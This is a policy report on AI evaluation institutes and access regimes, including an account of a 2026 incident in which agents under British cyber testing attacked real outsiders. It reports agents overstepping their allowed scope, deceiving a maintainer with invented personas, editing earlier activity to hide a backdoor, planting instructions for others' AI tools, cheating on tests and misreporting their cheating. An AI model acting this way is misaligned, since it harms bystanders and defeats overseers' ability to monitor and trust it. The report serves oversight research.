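### What the network has agreed

The network took its current name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with the UK as coordinator.

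In February 2026 the members announced eight points of consensus, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Several would have helped with the problems in the joint exercises. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, report each test separately, state the uncertainty, and check for faults (for instance by reading transcripts) even when resources are short. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently from place to place.

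The members left five questions open:

- whether to base tests on a theory of how a model could cause harm
- what to prioritise when money, people and time are limited
- what to publish and what to withhold
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a whole system and not only the model inside it

The eight points cover how to measure, without setting a standard for how secure a model should be. Ten members with different interests can agree on methods of measurement more easily than on such a standard.

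The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It covers tests that a program or another model can grade, and advises evaluators to check a representative sample of the automated grades against human judgement. It excludes attacks on safeguards and refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents. The network therefore still has no agreed practice for most of the tests that matter to security. The guidance also leaves open whether a version of a test that uses less computing power is good enough, which matters most to the poorest members.

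UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as the next priority. Three members published their own answers to some of the open questions. France's institute advised evaluators to identify the decision a test will inform, start with a light test, and go deeper only if that test finds something.

### National work in South Korea, Canada and Singapore

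South Korea's institute used the tasks from the third exercise in its own study. It ran Model A at eleven temperatures, five times each, and found that temperature had no significant effect on safety. It also compared six open-weight models of various sizes. Larger models generally passed more often, but in one family the larger model did worse on fraud. AI judges graded these runs, and the Korean team suspected that some verdicts were wrong, so the exception may not be real.

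Canada's institute tested Granite Guardian, a small open model that screens requests, as a defence against the Farsi prompts. It flagged all the fraud prompts and 96.5% of those about sensitive information. The second figure roughly matches 28 of the 29 malicious requests in that group, so the test probably left out the harmless ones. If so, the test doesn't show whether the filter can distinguish malicious requests from harmless ones, since blocking every request in Farsi would have scored just as well.

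Singapore emphasises testing finished products. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot dealt more with reliability than with deliberate attacks, but it gave the testers practice on real applications, which the joint exercises did not. Singapore also organised a red-teaming challenge across several cultures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites the challenge as evidence that models have culture-specific blind spots, and notes that the same answer may be harmless in one country and dangerous in another.

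### Specialising or keeping national capacity

None of this work required confidential information from a company. A team with a few fluent speakers, some programmers and ordinary access to a model could repeat most of it. There is a good case for dividing the work by language, because a jailbreak in Swahili works just as well for an attacker in London as for one in Nairobi, and Kenya's institute is better placed to find it. If ten institutes each ran the same English benchmark, they would mostly duplicate each other's results.

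Specialising works only if the institutes share what they find. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends keeping jailbreak methods out of public reports but sending them securely to developers and to bodies such as the network's members. It also suggests that institutes keep private test sets, since companies can't train their models on questions they have never seen. The UK and US institutes have the most to share, but sharing is harder for them. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that they should pass on some kinds of information, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case. A small institute that depends on them will therefore sometimes get a conclusion without the evidence behind it.

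A smaller institute also has to trust its partners. In February 2026 NIST wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal for a government agency, but a country deciding whether to buy an American model might want a second opinion. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that experts and policymakers at a private meeting in Ottawa feared that the US was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. These worries are anonymous and are not evidence that anyone has slanted a result. Still, a partner can stop testing or sharing after an election, and it takes years to build a competent team.

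Most countries cannot achieve full independence, because local expertise alone does not give an institute access to a company's unreleased model. A more realistic minimum is a team that can download an open-weight model, rerun another institute's published test and read the transcripts critically. Australia and Japan did something close to this in the second exercise, when they ran the Mandarin and Japanese tests independently of Singapore.

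A smaller institute can build on existing organizations. France formed its institute, INESIA, in January 2025 from four existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and LNE, a measurement and testing laboratory. By then, LNE had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over 15 years (LNE, 2025).

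## The 2026 incident during British cyber tests

In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing tried to deceive and attack people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI was measuring how well the models could hack, not how well their safeguards held. But institutes now test the robustness of agents as well as chatbots, and some of those tests carry the same risk.

### Nineteen actions outside the test

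The test used two cyber ranges, simulated networks built for hacking exercises. An agent had to break into the range and find a hidden piece of data called a flag. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
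|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, in which victims receive malicious code from a source they trust. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages to real people and planted instructions for their AI coding tools to find.

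The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, though some of the agent's actions had limited effects outside the test. It acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent.

Mythos 5 broke the bounds of the test in about a fifth of its runs, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts and material. OpenAI (2026) explained that Sol reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public. Sol also put attack code meant for the range on a server open to the internet, though the setup didn't work.

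AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the first unsanctioned actions had come three days earlier. The monitoring covered AISI's systems in general and was not built for this test, so an agent that did not use Tor might have continued for longer.

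AISI therefore began checking its past tests for similar behaviour. Such searches can miss incidents. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber tests and found three incidents in which Claude had entered real systems. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts the first scan had left out, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

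### Why realistic tests are dangerous

The agents in the incident reached the internet through a connection AISI had given them on purpose. None of AISI's agents broke out of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which they ran. AISI had worked on the danger of such escapes. In March it published a benchmark of agents' ability to escape from sandboxes, and in early July it described using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform.

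AISI had given the agent internet access because human attackers can download tools, and an agent that can't may look less capable than it is. It had also switched off the companies' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. Finally, it had moved from simple hacking puzzles to custom networks because the puzzles were unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). All three choices make the results a better guide to what an attacker could do with the model, but the first two also make it easier for the agent to harm someone.

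AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, had warned that more capable models are harder to test safely. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and by its own account it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

The setup also had mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go out of bounds to solve the task. But agents also misbehaved in runs with the correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain their behavior. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it had no rules on how they could use the internet. A human tester would be very unlikely to take that omission as permission to deceive a stranger.

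Cutting the internet connection is the obvious remedy, but an institute has to check that it worked. On 29 July the testing company Irregular reported another incident to OpenAI. Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site. Anthropic's four incidents also began with a test that was connected by mistake.

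An ordinary jailbreak test of a chatbot produces only text, so it carries little of this risk. The risk arises when testers test whether a jailbroken agent can finish an attack, as AISI did with GPT-5.6. If the jailbreak works, the agent is about as unrestricted as one whose classifiers are off, and the institute needs to contain it just as carefully.

### Did Mythos 5 know that its targets were real?

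During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas". It may have mistaken them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on behalf of AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would hurt anyone.

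With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16, it went on attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

These results are strong evidence that the attacks were not an honest mistake. They also suggest a plain prohibition would have prevented most of the attacks with almost no downside, though an institute couldn't rely on one that fails 12% of the time. The failure rate could be lower if the prohibition were in the user's own instructions, where a tester would normally put it.

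Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers it cited a file for an AI coding assistant in the project, though many human programmers' projects have one too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect it arose because training rewarded models for finishing tasks. Their evidence for that cause is indirect, because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model.

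Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same problem to a lesser degree. They often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what models said and what they did was clear in just three Claude models.

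Motivated reasoning makes agents harder to monitor. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed a separate incident at the company, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate. An institute should therefore also monitor an agent's network activity, which is how AISI caught Mythos 5.

### The pause

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it had made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity authority:

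- Staff now have to justify internet access for each test, and the ranges have finer controls on what an agent can reach.
- Monitors watch each test as it runs and can flag or block actions that are out of scope.
- Designers assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and check that the task can be solved in the intended way.

The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had argued in August for the second change. Muncaster (2026) quotes him in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* as saying that detection "after the fact of an incident will not be enough".

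By 1 October AISI could resume most of its testing, and it described the work so far as a first phase. The most dangerous tests had stopped for about two months. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, so a two-month pause uses up between a quarter and a half of the time in which a warning about a new closed model is most useful. Making tests secure also takes money and staff.

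AISI has since returned to testing agents on its ranges. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, broke into the hardest corporate network AISI has built in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The new controls evidently still let AISI measure strong hacking ability. But a setup error gave the model a head start, so configuration mistakes can still make the tests less accurate, even when nobody outside is at risk.

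### Testing GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

During the pause, AISI wanted to find out before GPT-6 Astra's release whether it would behave as Mythos 5 had, but could not safely test this on the live internet. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which another AI model simulated everything around Astra. No computer ran Astra's commands, and the other model wrote a plausible result for each one. AISI could therefore switch off the classifiers without putting anyone in danger.

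In each of the test's 100 scenarios, the agent received a hacking challenge with a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to solve it, like the summaries in the real incident. The researchers recorded how far the agent went towards attacking somebody else, from looking into an outside project to trying to deliver malicious code.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reported the September result. In October, Järviniemi and colleagues published figures for eight models:

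| Model | Simulated runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The difference between Astra's two figures is small enough to be due to chance, since a rate based on 300 runs has a margin of error of at least five percentage points.

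A low rate in this table can have several causes. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it mainly cited practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs, and might have attacked more often in a longer test. The newer Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is more reassuring. But they suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their behaviour was being tested, so they may act differently when they don't suspect a test.

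Astra's result may instead overstate how readily the model would attack on the real internet. In 89% of its runs, Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated, and a model that believes nothing is real may attack more readily. Only about 33 runs lacked such a statement, too few to estimate precisely how Astra would act if the simulation convinced it.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway. Mythos 5 had called real people simulated, and OpenAI found that models in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use reasoned that they were in a simulation. Astra's attacks also broke the rules of its task whether or not the targets existed, which is a good argument that Astra is willing to exceed its instructions. However, the 32% figure is not a forecast of how often Astra would do so in real work.

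Simulation is of little use for measuring hacking ability, because the simulating model determines whether an attack works and can be wrong. It suits some robustness tests better. To find out whether a planted email hijacks an agent, a tester needs to see what the agent tries to do, and can simulate the bank or mailbox. But simulation can't reveal flaws in a product's own software, like those CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent.

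### Cheating on cyber tests

On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned actions, AISI had reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat. It defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that was outside the task's scope or against its rules. The agents in the incident were also cheating by this definition.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the cheating rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Among other things, the models searched the web for answers, got around the sandbox's limits and probed the software that ran the test. When asked afterwards, they admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time, so testers can't rely on a model to report its own cheating.

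Cheating can inflate a capability score. Suppose a model finds the flag in 60% of all runs, and does so by cheating in 12% of all runs. Without cheating, it would have scored between 48% and 60%, because it might have solved some of those tasks anyway. Whether the cheating runs should count depends on what the test is meant to measure. Looking up a published answer shows no hacking skill, but breaking through the limits of a sandbox shows some, which would be useful to a criminal.

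Most robustness results are less exposed to this problem. In a jailbreak test, a person attacks the model, which has no flag to find. But institutes increasingly use AI agents as attackers, and an agent rewarded for successful attacks might fool the grader instead of the target, making the target look weaker than it is. Cheating also matters when testers measure what a jailbroken agent can do, since that is a capability test. In both cases, somebody has to read a sample of the transcripts.

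### An agent that identified the institute

In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running in a sandbox on its research platform. AISI had tried to hide clues about where the agent was. According to AISI, the agent still identified the organisation running it and one of the people operating it, and worked out when the institute had done some of its research.

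This single experiment showed what an agent can learn about its surroundings, but did not show that this knowledge changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses some evidence on that from Anthropic, which examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during behavioural tests. In 43% of transcripts, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

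A model that recognises an institute could deliberately do badly on a capability test, which could seriously affect the results. In a robustness test, a model that suspects it is being tested might refuse more often or be more cautious about planted instructions, and so look safer than it is. A successful jailbreak or hijacking still counts, whatever the model suspected, but failed attacks become harder to interpret, and a claim that a system is robust rests on those failures.

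An institute could measure how much signs of a test affect its results by running the same attacks in two environments, one with its name and the usual signs of a test and one that imitates an ordinary customer's setup. If attacks succeeded 5% of the time in the first and 8% in the second, the institute would need roughly 1,050 independent attempts in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

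## Access by agreement and access by law

Anyone can open an account and test a released product. To test an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards switched off, an institute needs either the company's consent or a legal power to demand access. Britain and the United States rely on consent. The European Union has had this legal power since 2 August 2026 but has made little use of it.

### The American agreements

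CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Under these agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. NIST says companies frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI can run tests in classified environments, and staff from other agencies may take part. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

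The word "frequently" describes a common practice without making it a duty. NIST's announcement sets no minimum testing time, no rule on who may publish the results, and no penalty for a company that declines or delivers a model late. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but notes that no company or federal agency is legally obliged to listen to it.

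Companies still have reasons to cooperate. In June the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, so it can evidently restrict a model without a law requiring testing. A company that fears this may prefer to let CAISI test its model first.

According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, an executive order of 2 June 2026 requires agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies must also design a voluntary framework in which companies give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer three days and still be within the framework. By comparison, AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 took about three months. The order states that it does not authorise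 mandatory licensing.

The White House, more than the companies, has limited what CAISI publishes. CNN reported, in a story carried by KQ2, that CAISI deleted its notice of the May agreements within days at the White House's request, because the notice would conflict with the coming order. Officials later told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI did publish assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July.

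Some officials want the National Security Agency to handle testing, according to another CNN report, carried by KEYT. Others object that the agency's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. Those rules would probably also make publication rarer.

The administration has meanwhile asked companies to pay for outside checks. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the end of January, each is to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls, and aims to have a committee of independent directors review its compliance. These pledges are voluntary too, and they include no deadline for the auditors to finish.

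### The British agreements

The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. The memoranda are voluntary and create no legal duty to hand over a model, so AISI has to negotiate the details of each test with the company.

Voluntary agreements produced little access at first. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies backed a plan for governments to test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute, AISI, anything close to pre-release access. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI some of the deepest access any outside tester has described.

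The company still sets the timetable. AISI could not make OpenAI delay GPT-5.5 until it had checked the final safeguards.

AISI has more freedom to publish than CAISI seems to have. It named GPT-6 Astra when it published its finding about the model's unsanctioned attacks. However, most of its jailbreak results for named products have appeared in the companies' own system cards, and its *Trends Report* did not name the systems.

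Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but AISI still has no power to order a test.

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand documents and information from the makers of general-purpose models. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, so it is not limited to black-box access.

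The Commission can then ask the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, points out in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

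Sources disagree about whether the AI Office can restrict models from the European market. Barry Scannell of the Irish law firm William Fry told MLex (2026) that it cannot, and that fines are its strongest power. The Next Web lists restricting market access among the office's powers. The Act's wording explains much of the disagreement, because it lets the Commission request a restriction and fine a company that ignores the request. The Commission therefore depends on the fine being large enough to make the company comply.

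Suppose a company with a turnover of €40 billion would lose €300 million by delaying a release for a test. The maximum fine is €1.2 billion. A company that considers only money will delay the release only if it thinks the chance of a maximum fine is above one in four.

Before August, the Commission could get access to a model only if the company agreed. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that Anthropic had also offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company that stalled for months today would risk a fine.

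A body that can demand access to a model still needs the ability to test it well. In July, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced a call to build up the EU's capacity to evaluate AI, especially in cybersecurity. She hoped to have it running by 2027. The European Commission expects this capacity to strengthen third-party assessment and support the AI Office's regulatory work.

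### The Code of Practice

The Act states duties in general terms. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how the makers of the most capable models can meet them. Signing is optional, and Meta declined when the code came out, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

A signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers its protections should stop. These must include insiders, as well as outside attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard of 2025, which excluded sophisticated insiders, might not have met this requirement.

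Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model's most serious risks, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. With so few specialists available, the second exception could become a common excuse. A national institute could make that exception harder to use by keeping a public list of evaluators it considers competent.

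### The investigations and the research exemption

The first serious test of the Act concerns models that were not yet on sale. In July OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into three outside organisations during tests. By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex.

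OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews story relayed in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In a speech in Dublin, Virkkunen said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

In December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent information requests and was assessing the replies.

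The companies may have a good defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as such testing, which the Act defines as a temporary trial, outside a laboratory or simulation, meant to gather reliable data. Nobody at OpenAI planned a trial on Hugging Face, so the exception seems unlikely to apply.

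The Commission also told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to clarify the exemption, and the law changed if the exemption turns out to be broad. He thinks the risk begins once the technology exists, even if the public can't buy it yet. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, argued that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent is loose in the real world.

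The outcome also affects ordinary robustness tests. If the exemption is broad, the Commission may be unable to demand access to a model until the company has put it on the market. Testing before release, when repairs are easiest, would then depend on the company's consent in Europe, as it does in Britain.

### Bills in the United States

Congress has not made testing compulsory. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that includes a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more detailed proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

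| Proposal | Who would test | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model meets government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government approves the model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE draft would require tests before a company uses a model internally, as well as before it sells one. That would avoid the European argument about when a model reaches the market. The draft is also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim considers far too slow. OpenAI took about five months in 2026 to go from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra.

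California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An institute can use such laws to learn what a company claims to have done, but somebody still has to attack the system to test a claim about robustness.

### Does voluntary testing work?

The White House defended the voluntary approach on principle when it issued the June order. It said it was not overseeing AI models, because "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House issues executive order on AI innovation and security*. This is a better argument against licensing than against testing, because an institute can attack a model and report the results without deciding whether the company may sell it.

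A more practical case for agreements is that engineers will probably tell a trusted tester where a system is weak. They would be more likely to check with a lawyer first if the tester could use the answer to fine the company. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, argued in May that working with industry helped the centre expand its work "at a critical moment". OpenAI gave AISI deep access in 2025 and quickly repaired ChatGPT Agent, which supports his argument.

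Supporters of compulsory testing reply that companies decide where cooperation ends. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate, arguing that recent commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and that audits must be mandatory and independent. FAR.AI, which ran the cost comparison of jailbreaks, also signed. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had welcomed the June order but called on Congress to make its protections mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

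The unfinished check of GPT-5.5, the EU's wait for Mythos and the documents its AI Office found insufficient all support their view. These companies supplied too little or too late rather than refusing outright, and an agreement without deadlines gives a tester no remedy for that.

The best argument against relying on law is that a company can obey a law and still be unhelpful. It could provide the access the regulator specified and answer questions literally, but not say which part of the system its engineers worry about. A regulator with few specialists might not notice. A law would not necessarily get results published either, since it was the White House that told CAISI to stop its reports. A government with the power to block models could also use that power against a company it dislikes.

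Bank supervision suggests that companies can still cooperate when testing is required by law, since banks' defenders review the compulsory test attacks with the testers afterwards. A law on AI testing could guarantee the terms companies have the most reason to resist, such as a minimum test period, a retest of the released version, and the institute's right to publish a summary. Companies could still offer deeper access by agreement, including candid conversations with engineers, which would be difficult to require by law.

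### How much access is enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside testers need white-box access. They also recommend "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. Such material can help testers find problems they would not have thought of.

Recent tests partly support the case for deeper access. An institute looking for a backdoor needs the weights, and one testing resistance to tampering has to retrain the model. The case is weaker for jailbreaks, since AISI's Boundary Point attack defeated two companies' classifiers with only black-box access. Deeper access matters most when attacks fail, because it lets the tester check whether the system is strong or the attacks were poor.

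Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving an institute access to their models. An institute that held the weights of five companies' models would be a more attractive target for spies than any one of the companies. Its reports of unrepaired flaws would be useful to criminals, and its staff might later work for a competitor. Companies can also question how well an institute contains the models it is given, because agents attacked outsiders during AISI's cyber tests in July 2026.

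Most of these risks can be reduced without limiting auditors to black-box testing. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises, or use a remote interface that runs white-box methods without letting anyone download the weights. Contracts can restrict what auditors disclose and whom they work for, as they do in finance. But if all the tests run on the company's computers, the institute has to trust that the model there is the one customers will get, and the company may be able to watch the testers' methods and prepare for them.

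As a reasonable compromise, the institute could keep its attacks secret until testing ends, then share them so the developer can fix the weaknesses. A cryptographic fingerprint could confirm that the released weights match the tested ones, but it doesn't cover classifiers and other safeguards outside the model. The institute would therefore need to repeat some attacks through an ordinary account after release.

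### Testing without permission

Independent researchers usually have neither an agreement nor a legal right to access. Their most common risk is losing their accounts. A company's automated systems may be unable to distinguish a researcher testing jailbreaks from a criminal using them, and many terms of service forbid attempts to get around safeguards.

Computer misuse law is a less likely but more serious danger. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. By the same reasoning, somebody who types a jailbreak into their own account probably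 doesn't commit this crime merely by breaking the terms of service. A researcher who opens new accounts after a ban is in a weaker legal position, and one who accesses other users' data is in a much weaker one.

Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It is also unclear whether getting a chatbot to explain a nerve agent counts as finding a "security flaw" under the policy.

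Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and, as passed, contained no defence for good-faith research. Security professionals have campaigned for years for such a defence, and a minister said in December 2025 that the government was looking at adding one. Under either country's law, people who attack an open-weight model on their own computer run little risk of this kind, because they aren't accessing a company's system. This may push independent research towards open models, even though closed ones have more users.

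Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise is harder to keep, because a criminal could pose as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants, and that companies could let researchers appeal suspensions. A national institute could also vet applicants, at least those in its own country.

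Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not disrupting the service or misusing people's data. A company may normally delay publication of a finding by at most 30 business days. But the company chooses which evaluators get this access, and a researcher it turns down has only an ordinary account.

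## Money, staff, computing power and time

### What the institutes have

An institute with access to a model still needs people to attack the model, computers to run the attacks, and enough time before release. Britain has given its institute far more money than the United States, Canada or Australia has given its own.

| Institute | Budget | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million for 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30 | October 2025 |
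| UK AISI, additional money | £120 million | October 2026 |
| CAISI (United States) | Up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year | January 2026 |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | November 2024 |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | Late 2025 |

The annual British figures come from AISI's parent department (DSIT, 2025), which planned the £60 million a year "to maintain current operations". A flat budget buys a little less each year as prices rise. The extra £120 million appears in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the government spread it evenly over the three years from April 2027, AISI would have £100 million a year.

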